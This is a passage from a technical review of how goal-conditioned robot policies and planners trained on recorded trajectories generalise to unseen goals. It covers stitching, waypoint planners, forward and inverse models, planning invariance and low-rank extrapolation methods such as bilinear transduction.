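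The Monte Carlo methods did much better in Few-to-Many. On a five-by-five grid, agents trained with one of three boxes already in place, then were tested on moving all three. Contrastive reinforcement learning and C-learning lost little performance in the test, although they had no explicit mechanism for stitching. The bootstrapped Q-network lost almost none. A Monte Carlo version of the Q-network did poorly, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute mostly to weak exploration. In a four-box version, contrastive reinforcement learning still performed well after training that required moving only three boxes.

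The benefit of larger networks mentioned earlier came from enlarging the *critic*, the network that estimates future success. It grew from two layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each, which narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both families. Contrastive reinforcement learning, the Monte Carlo Q-network and the bootstrapped version of C-learning gained the most. Bortkiewicz and colleagues note that their evidence comes from a simple grid world with sparse rewards.

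### How both findings can be true

Supervised training guarantees nothing about a pair like A with goal E, but a network may still happen to learn one of the tied policies that go right at A. The experiments measure how often this happens in particular worlds. A high success rate in one world does not guarantee success in another.

The experiments also differ in ways that affect the result. The maze policies copied actions from a fixed record, while the agents in the box study collected 500 million transitions of their own and chose actions using a critic's estimates. These agents also acted quite randomly, with choices about as uncertain as an even pick among three of the six actions. An agent might therefore have carried a box to the diagonal quarter by accident, and training on later states would have used that accident as an example. So some of the withheld pairs may have been rare in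 the data rather than absent.

If the world is deterministic and the states are complete, recorded steps determine where any route made from them leads. In every such world that could have produced the six-state record, going right at A and then left at B leads to E. A network whose inductive bias tends to combine steps correctly will therefore be right about this route in all of those worlds. No network can be right about going left at D in all of them, because that untried action can lead to different states in two worlds with identical records. A better objective or a larger network might make stitching dependable, but neither can determine the outcome of an untried action.

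This also explains why researchers can design a method to combine steps, either through bootstrapping or by requiring the policy to act the same way whether it is given the final goal or a waypoint on the route there. Both approaches still need a way to recognise when two recorded states are close enough to join.

### The same gap in models that predict paths

Transformers trained to write out paths through a network of nodes show a similar pattern. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained such models on sequences listing a source, a target and then a path between them. The models learned to predict each next node, then were tested on writing a valid path for a new source and target. If choosing the next node counts as the action, this is a goal-conditioned policy, with the final node of each path as its goal.

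Wang and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer with enough units can solve the task for any such network of nodes. It needs one table of which nodes directly follow each node and another of which nodes can lead to each target. The question is whether training fills in the second table completely.

They analyse a simplified transformer in which the score for moving from node i to node k with target j is the sum of two weights:

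score(k) = M(i, k) + R(j, k).

M should be high when k directly follows i, and R should be high when k can lead to j. Training raises R(j, k) towards a useful level if k appears as a next step on a recorded path to j. If j occurs as a target but k is never a next step on a recorded path to it, every update lowers R(j, k). This happens both when k cannot reach j and when it can do so only by a route that joins parts of several recorded paths.

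Such a network would get from A to E in the six-state world. Trip 1 shows that B follows A and trip 2 shows that B can lead to E, so adding the two weights favours B. The architecture happens to combine these trips correctly. If we add a fourth trip that goes from a new state G to A and stops, the network should choose A to get from G to E. But A was never a step on a recorded path to E, so training has lowered its weight for that target. B has a high weight for target E, so it competes with A even though it doesn't follow G.

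Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that learning such unrecorded connections would increase the training loss. That is true here because the weights are shared. Raising the weight of A for target E would also make A more likely at other nodes on recorded paths to E, which would fit the data worse. If each pair of current node and target had its own weights, learning these connections would not change the loss, as was the case for the 23 open pairs in the six-state world.

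Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the effect on random networks of 100 nodes. They sorted the test pairs by how far the source was from a node that had appeared as a step on a recorded path to the target. They also tried training the model to predict the node after next as well as the next one. The best-performing two-node version on the harder pairs gave these results:

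| Steps from the source to a node recorded on a path to the target | Correct paths, next-node training | Correct paths, two-node training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 43.8% |

The sharp drop after one step fits the analysis. The 63.8% in the third row probably includes some lucky first moves, since a model that happens to pick a suitable neighbour then faces an easier problem. Adding layers and attention heads to the main network helped only slightly. Wang and colleagues had also found low accuracy on the harder pairs in models with six layers and six heads.

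Predicting two nodes ahead helps because it changes which weights training raises. Suppose another recorded path reaches D, then B, then E. When the model learns to predict B two steps ahead, the update raises the weight between target E and every node that leads to B, including A, although no recorded path to E went through A. The same update slightly strengthens a false direct connection from the node before D to A. In a simplified model, Zhong and colleagues found that these false connections had an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real ones. The newly learned connections between nodes and distant targets averaged 0.34, compared with 0.63 for those in the data.

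The improvement has limits. In networks of 300 nodes with the original layer width, plain two-node training reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 50.1% on pairs two steps away. With wider layers, the same training raised accuracy slightly. Every direct connection between nodes was in the training data, so an ordinary search program with the same data would have found a valid path for every test pair.

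## Does a planner keep the policy within its data?

A planner keeps the policy within its data only if each state the planner commands has followed the robot's current state somewhere in that data, and few planners check this.

In the usual design, the planner proposes a sequence of states leading from the current one to the final goal, and the policy receives the first of them as its goal. After the robot acts, the planner either moves on to the next state in the plan or makes a new plan from the robot's current state. The planner may be a graph search, or a video model as in the imagine-then-execute robots described earlier. This design is attractive because the policy only has to cover short steps, which next-state training prepares it for.

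### A plan made of recorded steps

Next-state training does not determine which action the six-state policy takes at A when the goal is E. A planner can avoid that input by setting B as the goal at A, then E as the goal at B. The record contains both state-goal pairs, each with a single action, so a perfectly trained policy goes right at A and left at B, and the robot reaches E. Dynamic programming over the recorded steps would find this plan.

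The same approach works in any deterministic world, because a perfectly trained policy always reaches a commanded state that is a recorded successor of the current one. If transitions are random, the robot may reach a different state, and the next state in the plan may not be a recorded successor of that one. The planner then has to start again from the state the robot actually reached, where the data may contain no actions.

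The planner also has to choose successors based on the final goal. If it only samples them in their recorded proportions, then by Yu's result the robot reproduces the behaviour policy.

If the planner instead commands C when the robot is at A, training doesn't determine the policy's action, because no single move from A reaches C. The robot may go left to F, where the recorded transitions end. Even if it goes right to B, it won't be at C as planned.

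### An accurate inverse model with a bad plan

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, describe a pilot experiment in which this design failed despite an almost perfect inverse dynamics model. In their simulated Two-Room task, an agent has to go through a doorway to reach the other room. An encoder from an existing world model turned each image into a *latent state*, a list of 192 numbers. The inverse model predicted the action from pairs of consecutive latent states in the data with an R² of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average action.

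The researchers planned by drawing a straight line from the latent state of the start to that of the goal, and gave the agent evenly spaced points along it as goals. The agent reached the final goal in 18% of trials, compared with 87% when the plan came from a search using the world model.

Such a plan has two faults. A point halfway between two latent states may not correspond to any image, so the inverse model receives inputs unlike its training data. A straight line also can't follow the route, which has to bend to pass through the doorway. Adding noise to the inputs during training helps with unfamiliar inputs but doesn't bend the path, and even the best amount of noise raised success only to 34%. Correcting the path three times with the world model and choosing among ten candidate paths raised it to 48%.

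Nguyen and colleagues conclude that finding a valid path is the bottleneck and that inferring the actions is comparatively easy. The results support this, but they don't show how much of the failure each fault caused. The best noise level may have solved one problem while adding another, since it more than tripled the model's error on held-out pairs.

### Commands too far ahead

A planner may also command a state that the robot could reach, but not within the number of steps the policy trained on. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, trained an inverse model on latent states one to three model steps apart. They then measured how well it predicted the first action towards states five and ten steps away:

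| Task | R² at five steps | R² at ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a pose) | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | −2.13 | −4.55 |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | −13.4 | −16.8 |

An R² of −16.8 means that the squared error is 17.8 times that of always guessing the average action. Many first actions may lead to a distant goal, and this ambiguity could bring the R² of even the best possible prediction close to zero, but not below it. The negative values therefore come from the model's own errors, and the large ones on Cube and Push-T suggest that it extrapolates badly beyond the gaps it was trained on.

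The obvious remedy is to train on the gaps that the policy will face. Nguyen and colleagues did this with later-state relabelling, giving the policy the number of remaining steps as Ghosh and colleagues had done. They also dropped the planner and commanded the final goal directly. With 50 steps to reach the goal, success depended heavily on the longest gap in training:

| Longest gap in training | Two-Room | Push-T | Cube | Reacher |
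|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 34.0% | 35.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| 5 steps | 81.5% | 46.5% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| 50 steps | 100.0% | 85.0% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

A larger network trained only on one-step gaps did slightly worse than the original on all four tasks, as one would expect if the missing pairs are the problem.

On Two-Room, the policy trained on gaps of up to 50 steps had an R² of only 0.20, yet it always reached the goal. R² measures agreement with the recorded action, and many other actions also make progress toward the goal. After acting, the policy chooses again from the agent's real new state, so small errors don't build up along an imagined path.

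This remedy needs recorded trajectories that connect each state to goals as far ahead as those in deployment. In the tests, each start and its goal came from the same recorded trajectory, so the tests included no pairs like A and E, which relabelling cannot supply.

### Correcting the plan

Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, kept the planner and corrected its plans. The planner was a video model that generated the frames between a picture of the start and one of the goal. It had not trained on either task, Push-T or navigation with a wall, and its plans often broke the laws of physics. The block changed shape, and the agent passed through it, jumped straight to the goal or appeared in two places at once.

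The correction relies on a *forward model* f, which predicts the next latent state from recent states and an action. Leaving out the earlier states for simplicity, the method looks for states z and actions a that minimise

λ₁ Σ D(z_t, v_t) + λ₂ ‖z_T − g‖² + λ₃ Σ ‖a_t‖², subject to z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).

Here v_t is the latent state of video frame t, D measures the difference in direction between z_t and v_t, g is the goal, and the λs are weights. The first term keeps the plan close to the video. The constraint makes the plan depart from the video wherever the forward model predicts that no action would produce the next frame. The robot executes the start of the corrected plan, and the method then solves the problem again from the new state.

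On Push-T with goals 25 steps away, the corrected plans did far better than an inverse model that followed the frames directly:

| Source of the video | Inverse model | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Video model without training on the task | 0% | 56% |
| Video model after training on 100 demonstrations | 10% | 80% |
| Recording of an expert | 52% | 98% |

Ziakas and colleagues also tried holding the states fixed at the video frames and optimising only the actions. With the fine-tuned video model, success fell to 12%, so most of the gain came from letting the states change. Blurring the expert recordings by averaging every three consecutive frames cut the inverse model's success from 52% to 16%, but the corrected plans still succeeded 96% of the time.

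Planning from a bad video may work less well than planning without one. A search with the same forward model and no video succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 56% for corrected plans from the untrained video model. With 50 trials in each setting, this difference is a little under two standard errors. At 80 steps, corrected plans from generated videos succeeded at most 6% of the time.

*StableIDM* (2026) improves the inverse model and reports 53.8% success at grasping from generated videos, against 42.3% for the best alternative, but faults in the videos limited every method. *EVA* fine-tunes the video model instead. It uses a frozen inverse model to decode each video into actions, then penalises jerky motion and violations of the robot's speed and acceleration limits. These penalties rule out motions the robot cannot perform, but they don't establish that the actions would produce the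 frames. An inverse model can return a smooth, moderate action for an impossible transition, as at A with goal C, where both answers are legal moves.

A planner can also learn to recognise plausible trajectories without a forward model. In *Planning as Descent*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) corrupted recorded sequences of latent states and trained a scoring network whose gradient leads back towards the originals. In deployment, the method starts with a rough plan and refines it by following the gradient, and a separate model then supplies the actions. Trained on expert demonstrations of moving a single cube, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with at most 68% for earlier methods. The planning part needs only sequences of states, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a recorded action links each pair of neighbouring states in the plan.

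### Choosing actions by their predicted results

A forward model can also replace the inverse model. A search proposes action sequences, the model predicts where each leads, and the robot executes the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. Impossible commands are no longer a problem, because the search compares only actions the robot can take. If the record contains every action in every state and no hidden variable interferes, a perfectly fitted forward model is right everywhere. Next-state training on the same record would still not determine the inverse model's output for most state-goal pairs.

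If the forward model perfectly fits the five moves in the six-state record, a search over two moves can get from A to C and from A to E. But the record lacks seven combinations of state and action, such as going left at D. Each could lead to any of the six states, so 6⁷ = 279,936 deterministic forward models fit the record perfectly. If a user at D commands F, the search goes left whenever its model happens to predict that left leads to F. Correcting a plan with the forward model has the same problem, because a transition counts as "feasible" if the model predicts it.

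Scoring more candidates can make this worse. Suppose each untried candidate independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly predicted to succeed. The chance of at least one such error is about 10% with 10 candidates and 95% with 300. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that scoring more candidates makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in training. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that minimising the predicted distance to the goal does not require the actions or the predicted states to stay within the data.

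*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this problem in planners that improve actions by following the model's gradient, and retrains the model on corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories. The corrections have to come from the environment or a simulator because the original record does not contain them. A small average prediction error does not rule the problem out. In the tests of *stable-worldmodel* (2026), unfamiliar inputs appeared to explain planning failures better than the size of the prediction error did.

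*Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the forward model's error on the candidates with which a search begins. Its candidates are *skills*, which are learned codes for actions. If no error can exceed B, then in each state

error on first candidates ≤ error on recorded skills + B √(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded skills and the planner's starting distribution. With B = 1 and a divergence of 0.08, the second term is 0.2. The bound needs no assumption about how the network behaves outside the data, because it allows for the largest possible error wherever the distributions differ. But it covers only the first round. A search that then concentrates on the candidates with the best predictions changes the distribution, and the bound no longer applies.

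Jiang and colleagues combine the two kinds of model. Their inverse model proposes a sequence of actions, and the search draws its first candidates around that sequence. With distant goals and a small search of 30 candidates over ten rounds, this raised success on Two-Room from 22% to 80%. Giving the inverse model the goal from a different episode lowered success by 21.5 percentage points on average across their tests, so the proposals contained useful information about the goal even though their R² was negative. But the proposals only provide a starting point, and nothing in the later rounds keeps the search near recorded actions.

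### How far can a waypoint be from the data?

Planned states rarely match recorded ones exactly, so it would be useful to know how much mismatch is safe. Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, give a bound for a planner that passes intermediate states, or *waypoints*, to a policy trained with later states as goals. Let δ(s, w) be the expected distance from waypoint w after the policy acts on it in state s. Then

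E[δ(s, w)] ≤ ε + L · W₁.

Here ε is an upper bound on the average error on recorded waypoints along the path, and L is an upper bound on how fast the error changes as the waypoint moves. W₁ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the planned waypoints would have to move to match the distribution of recorded ones.

The proof pairs each planned waypoint with a recorded one. The error on the planned waypoint can exceed the error on the recorded one by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the bound. If ε is 0.1 metres, L is 2 and that average distance is 0.05 metres, the expected error is at most 0.2 metres.

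The record alone cannot supply a value of L that holds for off-support waypoints, because training does not determine the policy there. If the error can change 50 times as fast as the waypoint moves, the same mismatch allows an error of 2.6 metres. Shi and Li assume that L limits the error everywhere, but they also remark that the error can be arbitrarily large outside the training distribution, which a fixed L would prevent at any finite distance.

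Walls can make L large even if the policy is smooth. Shi and Li measure δ along routes the robot can take but measure the mismatch between waypoints in a straight line. Two points on either side of a wall one centimetre thick may be two metres apart by the robot's route, which would require an L of about 200.

A low training loss is also not enough to establish the value of ε, which must hold separately for each state and path. The average loss can be low even when errors on rare state-path pairs are large. The data must also contain suitable waypoints ahead of every state on the route. Shi and Li check this by requiring at least four candidate frames.

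In Shi and Li's experiments, success depended on the choice of waypoints. In one maze task, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 84% of the time when its waypoints were copied from recorded states in which it was moving in the right direction, and 62% of the time when the recorded states were chosen without regard to direction. This ordering agrees with the bound, although they estimated the Wasserstein distances by argument rather than measuring them. In a cube task, passing waypoints to a policy that had not trained with them cut success from 79.6% to 12.8%.

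Distant waypoints can reduce success even when the policy is trained to reach them. Shi and Li's planner identifies narrow passages that every route must cross. Using these distant passages directly as waypoints lowered success from 96.7% to 84.0% on one maze task. They then trained a policy with the passages as its goals. It succeeded 86.0% of the time across the maze tasks, compared with 89.7% for the same kind of policy trained and tested with nearer waypoints.

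## Which assumptions settle behaviour for unseen goals?

An assumption settles the behaviour for an unseen goal if every policy that fits the record and satisfies the assumption acts the same way on that goal. A weaker assumption only narrows the choice of policies. With no assumption, later-state relabelling leaves 8,388,608 deterministic policies for the six-state world, and they disagree on 23 pairs.

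Designers can often guarantee that a policy has an assumed property, for example by building it into the network's architecture. But the policy will reach unseen goals only if the actions that reach them also have that property, which depends on the environment.

### Smoothness

Suppose the policy returns a single number, such as a steering angle, and this number can change by at most L for each unit of distance between goals:

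|π(s, g) − π(s, g′)| ≤ L × distance(g, g′).

Suppose the record fixes the action at 0.5 for one goal, the commanded goal is 0.3 away, and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The action for the commanded goal can then differ by at most 0.6, so it must lie between −0.1 and 1.1. A second recorded goal, 0.2 away on the other side and with an action of 0.9, limits it to between 0.5 and 1.3. To satisfy both limits, the action must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

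The range widens quickly with distance. If steering angles run from −1 to 1 and L is still 2, a recorded action of 0 does not limit the steering angle for goals 0.5 or more away.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, calculate a range for how well a policy would do if it took actions that the behaviour policy never took. They assume smoothness, meaning that the true expected outcome of an action changes by at most L per unit of distance. The alternative, fitting a model and trusting it outside the data, requires what they call a "strong and unverifiable assumption" that the model extrapolates accurately. Their analysis covers single decisions, not sequences.

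For example, suppose 80% of a robot's pushes start from positions where the same push has been recorded and succeeds 90% of the time. Nobody has tried the push from the other positions, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 72%, if every untried push fails, to 92%, if they all succeed. If each untried position is within 5 centimetres of a recorded one, and the success rate changes by at most 4 percentage points per centimetre, then the untried pushes succeed at least 70% of the time. This raises the lower limit to 86%.

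Khan and colleagues also prove that the bound at one untried position never tightens the bound at another. Going from a recorded position to an untried one by way of a third is at least as far as going directly, so the direct bound is at least as tight. The bounds are therefore easy to compute one position at a time, and they improve only with more recorded positions or a smaller L.

Someone still has to choose L and the distance measure. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it, and using domain knowledge to choose the distance measure.

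The smoothness assumption can also be false. Suppose a robot faces a pillar with goals spread out behind the pillar, and should pass it on the same side as the goal. The best steering angle jumps as the goal moves from left to right, so the assumption fails for every value of L. A policy whose steering angle varies continuously with the goal must steer straight at the pillar for some goal in between. A policy that outputs probabilities can avoid this by gradually shifting probability from the left route to the right one as the goal moves.

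### Planning invariance

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study an assumption about distant goals. A policy is *invariant to planning* if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint that a planner would choose on the way there:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

In the six-state world, the planner could choose B as the waypoint both from A to E and from D to C. The record fixes "right" at both A and D when the goal is B, so invariance would then fix "right" at A with goal E and at D with goal C, the same two pairs that dynamic programming added. The number of deterministic policies that fit would fall from 8,388,608 to 2,097,152.

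The definition does not require the planner to choose good waypoints. If the planner chose F as the waypoint from A to E, invariance would force the policy to go left, into a state with no recorded exit.

With a good planner, invariance can produce *horizon generalisation*, meaning success at distant goals after training only on nearby ones. In a deterministic world, let the distance between two states be the number of steps on a shortest route. Suppose the policy takes a shortest route between any two states at most c steps apart. Suppose also that it is invariant to a planner that picks the midpoint of a shortest route, rounding up to a whole step. The proof then goes as follows:

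1. Take any goal up to 2c steps away. Its midpoint is at most c steps away.
2. By invariance, the policy takes the action it would take for the midpoint. That action starts a shortest route to the midpoint.
3. The midpoint lies on a shortest route to the goal, so the same action also starts a shortest route to the goal. The next state is one step closer.
4. The same reasoning applies from the next state, and so on until the policy reaches the goal.

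The policy therefore takes a shortest route to every goal up to 2c steps away. Repeating the argument with 2c in place of c extends this to 4c, then 8c, and eventually to every goal the policy can reach. If the policy was trained on goals up to 10 steps away, four doublings extend the result to goals up to 160 steps away.

The proof requires the policy to master all nearby goals from every state, so a high average success rate is not enough. A policy that has mastered every short trip except the one through a particular doorway fails on every long trip that has to use that doorway. In the six-state world, the premise fails at C, E and F, where the record has no actions. Myers and colleagues exclude unseen states from their analysis, so their theorem covers new combinations of familiar states and goals.

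Without invariance, mastering nearby goals does not guarantee success on distant ones. In a long corridor, for example, a policy could walk towards any goal up to 10 steps away but walk away from any goal further off. It would reach every goal within 10 steps and none beyond that. Myers and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction, which changes the action only for a goal one step beyond the training range. Invariance excludes the corridor policy because the midpoint for a goal 11 steps away is 6 steps away in the same direction.

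Invariance to planning does not help either unless the policy succeeds at nearby goals. A policy that acts at random regardless of the goal is perfectly invariant to planning, but it performs badly at every distance.

### How far does planning invariance reach in practice?

A policy can achieve planning invariance by choosing actions with a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The distance is called a *quasimetric* if it can also differ by direction, as it must when a robot can drop off a ledge but cannot climb back. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that always minimises the remaining distance can break ties in a way that makes it invariant to a planner using the same distance. Some network architectures satisfy the triangle inequality for any weights, even before training.

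The policy and the planner then agree, but both may be wrong. The triangle inequality limits how long a distance can be but does little to stop it from being too short. In the six-state record, A is one step from B and B is one step from E, so the distance from A to E can be at most 2. Nothing in the record prevents a network from estimating the distance from F to E as 0.5. Going left from A to F and then on to E would then appear to take 1.5 steps, and the policy would choose that route. A method can avoid this by treating two states as far apart unless a chain of recorded steps connects them.

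Myers and colleagues tested this in a small maze with 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps. These trajectories connected only 14% of possible start-goal pairs. A policy that followed distances estimated directly from them did poorly on distant goals. The researchers then replaced each estimate with the length of any shorter route through a third state, and repeated this until no estimate changed. The corrected policy generalised almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner did not improve it. The correction is much like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, so this result mainly confirms the theory.

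Neural networks did less well. Myers and colleagues describe their performance with a number η, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. In the same maze, η was about 0.8 for a method with a quasimetric architecture. It was about 0.5 for methods that use the ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations, known as L2 distance. If η stayed the same at every doubling and the policy always succeeded within its training range, success rates would fall like this:

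| Distance, as a multiple of the training range | Success with η = 0.5 | Success with η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 32 | 3% | 33% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 11% |

They also define a policy's *reach* by adding up its success rate over all distances, with the training range counting as 1. In the worst case this is

reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η < 1/2, and infinite otherwise.

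Each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before, at η times the success rate, so each term after the first two is 2η times the previous one. With η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, and with η = 0.4 it is 3. At η = 0.5 the reach is infinite, even though the policy would almost always fail at goals 1,024 times as far away as those in training.

A harder test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 8 controls and a state described by 27 numbers. Myers and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps on goals at most 10 metres from the start, then commanded goals further away. No method generalised perfectly, but some kept part of their success at greater distances, and both the learning algorithm and the network architecture affected how much. In a winding maze for the Ant and in a task with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric architecture again kept more of its success than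 a standard one as distances doubled.

These agents chose actions using a learned distance or value. A policy learned through next-state training has no such distance to constrain, so a designer would have to impose invariance on its actions directly.

### Low-rank structure

Planning invariance depends on familiar waypoints, so it does not help with a goal in a region that no recorded trajectory entered. One assumption that can help there is that the right action depends on its inputs through only a few factors. The simplest case is a table with one missing entry, which might hold the force a robot should use for each combination of object and target:

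| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Object 2 | 3 | ? |

A table has *rank one* if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Moving from target 1 to target 2 then multiplies the force by the same factor for every object. That factor is 2 for object 1, so the missing entry must be 6. In a table of rank two, each entry is a sum of two such products, and the missing entry can be any number.

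Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study the general version. The expected answer for inputs x and y is an inner product ⟨f(x), g(y)⟩, where f and g turn each input into a list of features. They divide the table into four blocks, and the training data cover all but the bottom-right one. If the table has rank r and its top-left block M₁₁ is an invertible r × r matrix, the missing block is

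M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂,

which in the small table is 3 × ½ × 4 = 6.

The top-left block must contain every feature that matters in the missing block. If the top row were 0 and 0 instead of 2 and 4, the table would have rank one whatever the missing entry was, because the top row would carry no information about how the targets differ. A small top-left entry also makes the answer sensitive to measurement error. If that entry were 0.1, the answer would be 4 × 3 / 0.1 = 120, but measuring the top-left entry as 0.15 would change the answer to 80.

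Real data rarely have an exact low rank. Usually a few features matter a lot and the rest matter progressively less. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that extrapolation can still work in this case. Their guarantee for ordinary training requires a fairly fast decline in importance and no learned feature that is too weak, so they propose a two-stage training procedure that works with slower declines. Under their assumptions alone, ordinary training has no worst-case guarantee, so extrapolation may require a special algorithm even when the low-rank assumption is correct.

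The six-state record shows how the assumption can fail. Its actions can be put in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, using 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". After later-state relabelling, A and B both have a 1 for goal C, so their rows would be identical in a rank-one table. B has −1 for goal E, so A would need −1 there too. But A and D both have a 1 for goal B, so their rows would also be identical, and D has a 1 for goal E, so A would need 1. No rank-one table therefore fits the record. Rank-two tables do fit, but they allow any value at A for goal E.

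### Anchors and differences

A completely new goal has no column in such a table. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, get around this by describing a new input as a familiar input, the *anchor*, plus a difference. They call the method *bilinear transduction*. It writes the answer h for an input x as

h(x) = ⟨f(x − x′), g(x′)⟩,

where x′ is the anchor. Suppose the training inputs run from 20 to 40 and the new input is 45. The method can use 30 as the anchor, with a difference of 15. The training data contain the input 30, and they contain pairs that differ by 15, such as 20 and 35. Only the combination is new. The problem has become one of filling in a missing block, to which the low-rank results apply.

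Sine waves are a good case for this method, because

sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ.

The right side is a sum of two products, each of a function of the anchor and a function of the difference Δ, so the table has rank two. In experiments, the method extrapolated accurately on periodic functions but much less well on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the repeated structure of periodic functions. A polynomial of degree n can also be written as a sum of at most n + 1 such products, so an exact low-rank form evidently doesn't guarantee that the trained model will learn it.

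The method also extrapolates only a limited distance. With training inputs from 20 to 40, no recorded difference exceeds 20, so the highest input it can build by adding a recorded difference to a training input is 60. In the experiments, the method stayed accurate beyond the training range for a distance about equal to the range's width.

Netanyahu and colleagues prove that

error on new inputs ≤ training error × κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴),

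provided that the training error is at most σ²/(4κ). Both errors are average squared errors. M bounds the size of the answers, κ measures how thinly the training data cover the three known blocks, and σ² measures the strength of the weakest feature in the top-left block. With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the multiplier is 4,100. The bound shows that the error on new inputs vanishes as the training error does, but the training error may have to be tiny before the bound is informative.

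In simulated robot tasks, they trained policies on expert demonstrations with goals on one side of the workspace and tested them with goals on the other. The demonstrations came with their intended goals, so the training did not relabel anything. The average final distance from the goal was:

| Task | Expert | Ordinary network | Anchors and differences, ordinary network | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
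| Reaching a point | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Describing goals by anchors and differences was not enough without the bilinear form. On the reaching task, a plain linear model did as well as bilinear transduction, so a simpler assumption would have been enough there. But on the pushing task, the linear model did no better than the ordinary network.

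The method needs inputs represented so that the difference between two of them is meaningful. Subtracting one target position from another gives a direction and a distance, but subtracting the pixels of two photographs usually gives nothing useful. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the same method to offline reinforcement learning and treats it as a case of compositional generalisation, in which two separate functions extract features and an inner product combines them.

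### Bilinear Flow Policy

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to robots that see through cameras, which required solving two problems. First, subtracting one raw image from another does not give a meaningful difference. Second, an expert may reach the same goal in several ways, and bilinear transduction, which returns a single action, may average these good actions into a bad one, such as steering at the pillar.

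For the first problem, they pass the images through a vision network trained on other data and keep its weights fixed. Each input becomes a list of features from the images, the robot's own position and the goal, and the *residual* is the difference between the current list and the anchor's. For the second, they use *flow matching*, which generates an action by starting from random noise and moving it step by step along a learned velocity, so different starting noise can lead to different actions. The bilinear form applies to the velocity, which is an inner product of features of the residual and features of the anchor.

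The choice of anchor also matters. During training, the method takes candidate anchors from demonstrations at a similar stage of the task, and a second network learns which anchors let the policy predict held-out actions best. When a user commands an unseen goal, the method finds a demonstration whose goal differs from the commanded one by an amount similar to those seen in training. It then uses the second network to pick a moment in that demonstration as the anchor.

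Jung and colleagues prove that the error in the distribution of actions at unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error in the velocity. The constant contains the multiplier from Netanyahu and colleagues' bound and a factor of e^(2L + 1), where L limits how fast the learned velocity changes with the action. With L = 2 this factor is about 148, and multiplying it by the earlier 4,100 gives a constant of about 600,000. A training error of one in a million would still allow an error of 0.6 in the action distribution.

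The proof requires the low-rank form to hold, familiar residuals to cover the unseen goals, and the features to retain everything that affects the expert's choice. It also requires the training error to be small at each point along the flow, not just on average. Jung and colleagues write that their design makes the coverage and feature conditions plausible but does "not certify them".

They tested the method on five simulated manipulation tasks in seven settings. With camera images, the average success rates were:

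| Method | Familiar goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Flow policy without anchors | 91% | 30% |
| Bilinear transduction | 96% | 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% |

The new method succeeded 2.63 times as often as the matched flow policy on unseen goals, although the two performed similarly on familiar ones. Its success rate ranged from 100% for pushing a cube that always started in the same place to 48% for stacking cubes. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, varying the ball's starting position cut success at unseen goals from 99% to 54%. The method averaged 96% when given exact simulator states instead of images, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in vision.

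All the unseen goals in simulation were within about one training width of the recorded goals in each coordinate, the range in which bilinear transduction had worked before. The results are good evidence for extrapolation over that distance, but they don't show whether it works for goals much further away.

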